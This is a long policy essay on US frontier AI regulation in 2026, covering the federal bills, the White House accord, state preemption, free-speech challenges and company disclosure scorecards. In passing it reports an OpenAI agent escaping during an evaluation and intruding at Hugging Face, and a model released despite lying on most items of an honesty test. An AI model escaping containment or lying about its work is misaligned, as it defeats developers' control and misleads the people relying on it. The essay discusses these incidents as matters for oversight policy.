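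Such limits are difficult to write. A regulator can measure a company's computing power fairly easily, but *The Closing Window* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of at least three each year. After two years, a company using a fixed amount of compute could reach a capability that would have required nine times as much at the start. A limit on capability would address the real concern, but a company learns what a model can do only by training and testing it.

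In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A voluntary pause will probably last only while each company trusts its rivals to keep to it. A federal limit would remove the need for that trust among American companies, but it would not bind their Chinese rivals. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have gone further and announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence.

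Unlike the other remedies, liability takes effect after harm has occurred. If developers had to pay for harm their models caused to third parties, a company in Hugging Face's position could presumably claim damages from OpenAI without having a contract with it. The prospect of such claims also gives developers a reason to take precautions that no regulator has thought of. But no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, so liability gives too little incentive to prevent the worst outcomes. In a critique of one federal blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) says that liability for severe harm is what would give a developer's other duties consequences. It also considers liability the hardest part to define, because the blueprint stated it as a single principle without a workable standard.

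### Four bills in Congress

Four federal bills would enact parts of this programme, but none had passed by early December 2026. Three have a similar structure, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Under these three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced AI, the government could block dangerous models, and states could keep stronger laws. The fourth, older bill would give the work to the Department of Energy.

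Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. Private, independent verification organisations would do the testing, and the bill sets no binding federal safety standards. Officials would have to decide whether a model was too dangerous without a published standard, which could make their decisions hard to predict and easy to challenge. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the July version would have required model cards, risk-management frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, with duties that varied by the size of the developer. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, a considerable change from the July version, which would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

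Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system. In a news release carried by Targeted News Service on 3 December, Schiff's office presented the bill as oversight of the most advanced and most dangerous AI development. Independent verification organisations would examine each advanced model, as under FRONTIER, but the developer would need approval before releasing it. The developer would presumably have to give the verifiers enough evidence to support a decision. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

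Licensing at release would not have prevented the intrusion at Hugging Face. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agent responsible used two models, one of them an advanced internal prototype, and escaped during an evaluation for which the company had deliberately left safeguards off.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Jacobs, the Virginia Democrat Don Beyer and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, comes closer to covering that case. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before they were deployed, whether internally or to customers. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also have to produce safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties for violations. But OpenAI's agent escaped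 during the kind of test that the draft would make more common, so government evaluators would need rules for containing the models they examine.

The draft is also the first bill to address the pace of development directly. CAISI could require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

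The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act passed, but most of its other measures, including most of the duties on companies, would start 18 months later. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest problem. Jacobs describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law, and Maloy wants Utah and other states to have room to set their own safeguards.

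Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would give the Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, 90 days to set up a testing programme, and some of the tests could be classified. On request, developers would have to give the department, but not the public, their code, training data and model weights. A developer that didn't comply could not deploy its model, and ObjectSecurity, a cybersecurity company, puts the penalty at $1 million a day or more, compared with California's maximum of $1 million for a single violation.

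The ban on deployment depends on whether the developer takes part in the programme, so a company that cooperated fully and got alarming results could apparently still release the model. According to the bill's text on Congress.wiki, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent federal framework within 360 days. The programme would also develop options for managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, including "potential nationalization". The bill has no clause overriding state law.

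Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote in September 2026, after the summer's incidents. They wrote to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough," in a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

| | Who tests | What could keep a model off the market | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | A government decision to block it | Stay in force |
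| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Lack of government approval | Stay in force |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Failure to meet government standards, or an order from the Commerce Secretary | Stay in force |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy | The developer's failure to comply with the testing programme | No clause overriding them |

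The effect of a power to block AI models depends on when officials may use it. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico obtained in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model under the bill only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale defined as catastrophic in California's law. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

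The word "imminent" could exclude many cases. A model that reliably helped novices make a pathogen would be dangerous from the day of its release, but officials might be unable to show that anyone was about to use it to make one. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the then-current July version of the FRONTIER Act. Hashim adds that the draft might even make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the proposals as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

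### Who would do the testing

Critics of government testing doubt that the government has enough qualified staff to do it. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a pre-release testing requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every new model. An agency with too few experts would have to either delay releases or approve models it had barely examined. The EU's small AI Office already has a similar problem.

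One answer is to leave the testing to private firms. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, an organisation that promotes this approach, argues that lawmakers can't write perfect rules and then leave them unchanged. In a statement on the July FRONTIER Act, published by Capitol Releases, he called instead for a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Such firms could pay more than the civil service and compete to develop better tests.

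Verifiers might have a conflict of interest, because the companies they examine might also be their customers. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, and Illinois has a similar rule. This stops a developer from buying a particular verdict, but an auditor still knows that it may lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. Credit rating agencies had much the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis. The banks that issued mortgage securities paid for the ratings, and the agencies rated many bad securities as very safe.

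The small number of developers makes this worse. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories in the United States and suggests that, with so few, the government could assess them faster and more independently than a new private industry could. An auditor that worked for all five would lose about a fifth of its business if one left, while a government team would have only five companies to follow.

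If Congress chooses private auditors, it can weaken their incentive to please the companies they audit by having the regulator assign them and pay them from a common fund. New York and Illinois already plan to charge large developers for the cost of administering their laws, so developers would be used to paying for regulation. Government evaluators wouldn't depend on the companies for income, but those who worked inside one for years could come to see things its way or hope for a job there. Rotating them between companies would help reduce these risks.

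### Delay and error

Approval takes time, and some of the harm from delay falls on the public. If a licence took two months, a hospital or a security team would wait two months for a better model, while attackers might already be using a comparable foreign one. Companies might also release fewer models, each a larger and less predictable step beyond the last. Solender reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson has warned Congress not to "smother American innovation" with burdensome AI rules.

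Lawmakers could shorten the wait by having evaluators start work during development, as the SAFE AI Act would allow. They could also give officials a deadline, but they would then have to decide what happens when officials miss it. If the model could go on sale automatically, the licence would only give officials the power to block a release within a fixed period, and a company might gain by submitting its model when the agency is busiest.

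Critics object that official standards go out of date, which is a good reason to keep specific tests out of the statute. CAISI could revise a test without waiting for Congress, though an agency needs time to consult and to defend its decisions in court.

The more serious problem is that an approved model might not be safe. Newsom raised a version of this objection when he vetoed SB 1047. False assurance is a greater danger with a licence than with disclosure, because the public would reasonably take government approval to mean that the model was safe to use. The tests may not justify that confidence. Irwin notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is much more capable than the company's earlier models but also harder to monitor.

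Unverified documents can give false assurance too, and an evaluator with access to the model should catch some of what a company misses or leaves out. Regulators could also reduce the danger by publishing what they tested and reopening an approval when new evidence appeared. Congress would need to ensure that people could still sue an approved developer, or the licence would protect the company in the very cases where the tests had failed. For this reason, the Institute for Security and Technology supports liability with no blanket safe harbour, meaning no general exemption for companies that have followed the rules. The critics have found a real weakness in licensing as a single check before release, but their objection has less force if evaluators stay after approval and can order a halt.

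### A federal floor

The coalition wants stronger federal rules, but in its letter it urges Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), who also supports regulation, judged the discussion draft that preceded the July FRONTIER Act to be the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed. Bullock still thought the draft would do more harm than good as written, because it would displace so many state AI laws.

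A federal floor would let Illinois keep its audit requirement if Congress required nothing as strict, and would let other states respond to new dangers while Congress was deadlocked. Developers would have to satisfy both a federal regulator and any state with stricter rules. That burden is small while states copy one another's document requirements and deadlines, as New York and Illinois largely did with California's. It would be much larger if several states began approving models themselves, because the strictest could delay a release that the federal government had already allowed.

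## The case for voluntary commitments or a single national rule

Opponents of state AI laws often combine three separate claims: that voluntary commitments are enough, that a growing number of state laws burdens developers and protects the biggest ones, and that state disclosure laws are unlawful. A person can accept any one of these and reject the others. OpenAI, for example, wants a single national rule but would base it on the state laws. A court could also strike down part of SB 53 without deciding whether it was good policy.

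### Federal review before release

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), mainly concerns hacking. It directs security agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

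A developer can ask the government whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Early access is meant to help the partners strengthen their defences before attackers get similar tools.

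Trump's AI order states that it doesn't authorise a mandatory licence. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) explains that the 30-day review window is a maximum period of access, not a compulsory wait, and that the government gets no veto. Companies may still have a commercial reason to take part, because banks, hospitals and federal agencies might prefer a model that the government has examined.

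On 4 August officials showed leading companies the framework the order had called for. The administration doesn't plan to publish it, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). It reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither term was clearly defined. Officials from several agencies would review a nearly finished version of each model, and the developer's own staff would have limited access to it during the review. This is a stricter control on internal use than any in the state laws. The framework appears not to cover open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry Washington most.

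Critics doubt that this system is voluntary. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to both. Officials feared that foreign adversaries might use Fable to attack American companies and infrastructure, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI released it broadly after the administration approved the launch in July.

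*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues from these events that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Nolan much the same, calling the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". The two cases in one month show that the administration was willing to keep a model from the public, though they don't prove that every future model will need permission. A company deciding whether to volunteer for review would surely remember that willingness. Under an open licensing law, the company would at least know what standard it had to meet and how to appeal.

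### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

The second federal scheme relies more on the companies. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page document at the White House. Some reports call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, because Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

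Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four commitments for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep the model from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
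- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who also assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees all of this and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The document had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton. SpaceX attended in place of xAI, with which it had merged. Each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each will also "aim" to hold a board committee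 meeting by then, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

The public can read the accord, which Trump posted on Truth Social, and the list of deadlines, which the White House posted on X. None of the four commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings. The company hires the auditor, and the auditor reports to a committee of the company's board. The task force can ask about progress, but the accord gives it no power to inspect models or documents.

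The accord also sets no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

### Whether voluntary commitments are enough

The best argument for the accord is its speed. The six companies are due to have auditors about three months after signing, while the Illinois audits start in 2028. Auditors under the accord also check whether the controls work, which is a better test than the Illinois one of whether the company followed its own framework. If the companies decide next year that their standards are outdated, they can change them at one of their regular meetings without waiting for a legislature.

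In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Trump went further and told reporters that the companies should police themselves. He argued that the models are so complex that an outsider would find it very hard to examine them, even though the accord's third commitment is to bring in an outsider.

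Not all the executives who signed the accord claimed that voluntary commitments would be enough. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "a start", and its text accepts that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Alex Pascal, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR, as quoted by Duball, that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. His point about the race is the strongest objection. If an auditor's finding would delay a model by two months while a rival is about to release one, the board can overrule the auditor, and the accord doesn't require the company to tell anyone outside it.

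State law could make some of these promises enforceable. If a signatory writes the accord's controls into its safety framework, SB 53 obliges it to follow them. A signatory that falsely announces that an independent auditor has approved its controls on catastrophic risk could break the law's ban on misleading statements. The accord would therefore be more useful with SB 53 in force.

A state can also sue after something goes wrong and have a court decide whether its allegations are true, a process for which the accord has no equivalent. On 15 November California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). A court hasn't yet ruled on those allegations.

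### What many state laws cost

The US attorney general's January 2026 memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, makes the usual argument for a single national rule. It quotes Trump's complaint that state-by-state regulation creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and makes compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. Small companies can't spread their legal costs over billions of dollars in revenue as large ones can. On this view, state laws aimed at large companies end up protecting them from smaller competitors.

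This is a good argument against some state laws. California's consumer privacy law, for example, covers many ordinary businesses. In 2019 consultants to the state's Department of Justice estimated that initial compliance would cost about $55 billion. They assumed a cost for each firm, from $50,000 for those with fewer than 20 employees to $2 million for those with more than 500, and multiplied it by the number of firms they expected the law to cover. The result depends heavily on both assumptions, but it shows how a modest cost per firm can add up to a very large total.

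The frontier laws, by contrast, impose their expensive duties only on developers with revenue above $500 million. Suppose such a company needs 20 people to write its documents, deal with the state offices and prepare for audits. At $400,000 each per year, including overheads, they would cost $8 million a year, or 1.6% of revenue for a company at the threshold. If ten companies each spent that much, the total would be $80 million a year. These figures are illustrative, but the real cost would have to be many times higher to threaten a company of this size. The leading developers were also paying much of it before the laws existed.

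The argument about incumbents holds among large developers, although start-ups below the threshold are largely unaffected. The same $8 million is 0.016% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, so the burden relative to revenue is heaviest for a company that has just crossed the threshold. Legislators could reduce this effect by phasing in the duties as revenue grows.

The complaint about a patchwork is also stronger as a warning about future laws than as a description of the current frontier laws, because companies can satisfy all three states with one set of published documents. Compliance costs would rise quickly if a fourth state required a different test for biological weapons, or made companies publish what the others keep confidential. But most recent state AI legislation covers narrower subjects such as chatbots and automated decisions, as Duball notes. A start-up is much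 more likely to be subject to those laws than to SB 53, and a federal law could simplify them without changing frontier disclosure rules.

OpenAI accepts the case for a single national rule but would base it on state laws. Its June 2026 blueprint for a federal framework would write recent and pending state laws into federal law, an approach Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes as "reverse federalism". A developer would then have one set of duties, enforced nationally. If Congress kept those duties at least as strict as the states' own, the public would lose little at first, but it would be at risk later, when the technology changes and the states can no longer respond. Congress has so far failed to agree on any general preemption of state AI law.

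Small companies have reason to worry about the federal alternatives too. Smaller and open-source developers told Nolan that the August framework could entrench closed models that customers regard as "government-approved". Officials presented it to only a handful of companies. A start-up can look up what SB 53 would require of it once it grew, but it can't read the federal framework. The objection that state law favours incumbents therefore applies even more strongly to an unpublished federal framework.

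### Why an executive order can't displace state law

Trump tried to remove state AI laws with Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025. He told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court for unconstitutionally regulating interstate commerce, conflicting with existing federal rules or otherwise being unlawful. He told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws, including any that might compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The order also made some federal broadband funding conditional on states not having such laws, and Trump asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones.

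The attorney general created the task force on 9 January 2026, but neither the task force nor the order changes a developer's obligations under California law. Under the Constitution, Congress makes federal law, which overrides conflicting state law. A federal agency can also override state law, but only by using power that Congress has given it. The president can tell federal agencies how to use their powers, but can't cancel a state statute simply by opposing it. The communications commission's authority is also limited. Congress gave it authority over communications such as broadcasting and telephone networks, which have little to do with testing an AI model for knowledge of biological weapons.

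Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* sets out the steps the administration would have to take instead. Commerce must identify a law and refer it to the task force, the Justice Department must sue, and a judge must grant an injunction. Until then, the company has to comply with the law. Each step takes time, and even a preliminary injunction requires strong arguments.

Commerce's evaluation of state laws was due by 11 March 2026. The December order named only one state law, Colorado's, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). That law prohibits "algorithmic discrimination" in important decisions about people. xAI sued to block it on 9 April, and the Justice Department moved to join the case later that month. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* says this appears to be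 the federal government's first attempt since the order to invalidate a state AI law.

The department argues that Colorado violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to keep their products from unintentionally affecting groups such as races and sexes differently. A win on that ground would not affect SB 53, which has no rule on discrimination.

### Compelled speech

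The First Amendment is the more serious legal threat to disclosure laws because it limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them. Whether a law survives a challenge often depends on how strictly the court examines it.

The easiest test for a state to pass comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a 1985 Supreme Court case. An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court held that Ohio could require the ad to disclose this. Under this test, a state can compel disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a product or service if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate interest, such as preventing deception, and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome. Food labels and many consumer warnings rest on this rule.

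If the speech isn't commercial, or if the state makes a company take a position on a controversial subject, a court may apply strict scrutiny. The state must then show that its law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and most laws fail this test.

California lost a case of this kind in 2024. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the company that runs the social network X challenged a law requiring large platforms to report to the state how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar content. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that these reports weren't commercial speech and the requirement probably failed strict scrutiny. Requiring a platform to say what it counts as hate speech forces it to take a side in a political argument. In 2025 California settled and agreed not to enforce that part of the law.

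xAI is now making similar arguments against AB 2013, a California law in force since January 2026. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI claims that this compels speech, takes its trade secrets without compensation and is too vague, relying on the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments that IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* lists.

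In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while the case continued. He found that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing" (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law*, 2026), but an injunction requires a likelihood. He also faulted the company for relying too much on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). xAI therefore lost partly because of its evidence, and it could still win the case with better evidence. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* rightly warns against reading the decision as a ruling that the law is constitutional.

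xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), from an organisation that usually defends speakers against the state, supports California's side because transparency laws help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. On 18 November xAI asked the court to reverse Judge Bernal. By 28 November the court hadn't published a decision, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*.

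That decision won't settle whether SB 53 is valid, because the two laws have different requirements. SB 53 lets a company redact trade secrets, so xAI's complaint about losing them would be weaker against it. SB 53 also doesn't dictate what developers say. A developer that thinks its model poses no catastrophic risk can say so in its report, as long as the statement isn't misleading. But the platforms in *X Corp.* could choose their own words too, and California still lost. The better distinction is that a safety framework describes how a company tests and protects a product, which is closer to ordinary commercial information than a definition of hate speech is.

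The parts of SB 53 most open to legal challenge are those that call for contested forecasts, such as the chance that a model helps someone kill 50 people, rather than plain facts such as its release date. In late 2026 the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report greenhouse gases from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked duties to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. A developer could argue that a summary of catastrophic risk is more like the blocked reports on financial risk than the permitted reports on measured emissions. California could answer that preventing mass deaths is a much stronger interest than informing investors.

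Even if a court struck down the public summaries, the confidential incident reports and internal-use summaries would be easier to defend, because they don't require a company to say anything to the public and they go to officials who need them to protect public safety.

### Interstate commerce

The remaining constitutional argument is that one state shouldn't regulate an industry that operates everywhere. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have long inferred from this that a state may not discriminate against businesses from other states or burden interstate trade too heavily. xAI alleges that Colorado's law violates this limit by regulating companies outside the state, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

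The Supreme Court made such claims harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens, although farmers in other states raised nearly all the pigs. The Court upheld the ban and rejected the idea that a state law is invalid just because it changes how businesses operate elsewhere.

The frontier laws look easier to defend than the pork law. They apply the same rules to local and outside developers, and several of the largest developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are based in California. A challenger could still try to show that the burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with the local benefits. That would require evidence of compliance costs, which will probably be hard to find because developers can publish nearly the same document for three states.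 New York's ban on operating an unregistered frontier model might be easier to challenge, because a developer with no office in the state could lose a large market by failing to file a form.

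## Do developers disclose what they are supposed to?

In August 2026, seven months after California's SB 53 took effect, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told a hearing on the 10th that "it's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," Mission Local reported. Bauer-Kahan chairs the privacy and consumer protection committee, which had analysed the bill for legislators before it passed, so her uncertainty probably reflects a lack of evidence rather than inattention.

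Most of the existing evidence comes from academics and advocacy groups that score companies on their public documents. Their checklists only partly match the law, so a score doesn't prove that a company complied with the law or broke it.

### How much companies publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has tracked the openness of AI companies since 2023. In the newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale. The indicators range from a model's training data and computing power to its risk tests and its use after release. The average score was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023.

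IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points in a year, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37.

The drop in the average probably overstates how much disclosure declined. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* cautions that the 2025 edition was the first to change the original criteria. That edition also added companies that scored poorly, including xAI. The method partly explains the 2024 rise too, because companies could submit information that year that they had never published before. But some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

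SB 53 doesn't cover much of what the index measures, such as training data and energy use, so a company could fully comply with the law and still score poorly. The findings on risk tests are more relevant. Wan and colleagues found that companies ran many tests but often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so a model might have done well partly because it had already seen the questions. SB 53 wouldn't necessarily fix either problem, because it requires only summaries.

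Companies that had signed the EU Code of Practice scored slightly higher than those that hadn't. This is weak evidence that the Code works, since companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign. The index came out in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so it is more useful as a baseline than as a test of the law's effects.

Some early disclosures under AB 2013, California's separate law on training data, contain little information. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted documents under the law. OpenAI's short document lists public data, data from partners, and information from users and human trainers, a description that would fit almost any large developer. Google posted one similarly brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube.

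### Promises to the White House and at Seoul

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored companies' public conduct against the commitments that began in July 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, each with at least 60%. All six were members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

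OpenAI came first here, but in the same year's transparency index it ranked second to last among the six companies that Wan and colleagues had followed since 2023. Both results can be right, because the White House commitments concern security and testing much more than training data, but a company can choose which ranking to advertise.

Wang and colleagues had to rely on public information because the White House had created no way to monitor the commitments, so a company that kept a promise without announcing it could lose points. The commitments were also often worded too vaguely to establish what a company had to do.

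One of the Seoul commitments, to publish a safety framework by February 2025, is easier to check. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts twelve developers that published one after the summit, fewer than had signed the commitments. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI met the deadline only with a draft made up largely of placeholders, and published a fuller version in August 2025. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, had still not published a framework by mid-2026.

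xAI's framework also shows why a tracker that only counts documents can mislead. According to Gallagher, it barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. The company's explanation was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. That is a poor excuse, because a coding agent that lies about its work may do more damage than a chatbot that lies in conversation.

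### Grades for safety practices

The broadest recent assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas using 37 indicators, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. Scores use the US grade-point scale, where an A is worth 4.0.

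| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
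| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

Eight of the nine companies scored higher on information sharing than overall. That fits the idea that publishing documents is easier than running a safe company, but the category is an imperfect measure of openness. It includes whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, so a company that is completely open about its tests could still lose credit for disagreeing with the statement.

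The low grades also don't show who is breaking the law. Mistral came last, and the experts urged it to publish a full safety framework. But Mistral has signed the whole EU Code, which requires publication only in some circumstances, so the AI Office may have a framework that the public can't read.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify what companies tell it and must assume that their official reports are truthful. A developer that invented a reassuring test result would therefore get the same credit as one that ran the test. This limits all the scores described here, which mostly measure whether a company published something, not whether the document is true or the model is safe.

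### Changes that companies don't point out

Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, examined whether readers could learn what had changed in a company's safety framework from the company's own account of the revision. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers.

Eight of the revisions came with some explanation, such as a changelog or a blog post. These revisions contained 392 changes that affected the companies' commitments, and the explanations failed to clearly identify 64% of them. If mentioning the general topic of a change counts as identifying it, the figure is still 30%. xAI published no explanation for any of the other four revisions.

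An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. A later version dropped the figure and the dates and referred only to "historical rates", but in its announcement the company said it had "sharpened" its capability levels. A reader who did not compare the two versions would probably have thought that the threshold had become more precise.

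Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to a less binding place. By the stricter measure, companies failed to identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

This doesn't show that companies broke the law, because SB 53 requires them to explain why a framework changed but doesn't require them to list every change. Zhu proposes requiring such a list. Anthropic already publishes a marked-up copy showing every edit for some revisions, though it didn't do so for its largest one, in February 2026. Requiring a marked-up copy would take companies almost no effort, and it is hard to see a good argument against it.

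The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding, Zhu decided the disputed cases, and no other person coded the changes independently. When models repeated the work, their labels often differed on whether a company had fully or only partly announced a change. The labels differed much less on whether a change mattered, and coding by other Claude models also showed that most changes weakened commitments.

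### Which framework is binding

Companies also have some control over which of their documents the law applies to. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Gallagher calls the compliance document significantly thinner because it defines levels of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic has since removed three earlier versions from its website, so readers can't check its list of changes against the old texts.

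OpenAI, which had long assessed its models under its Preparedness Framework, adopted a similar arrangement in May 2026. It now offers its *Frontier Governance Framework* for SB 53, and the same document serves as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code.

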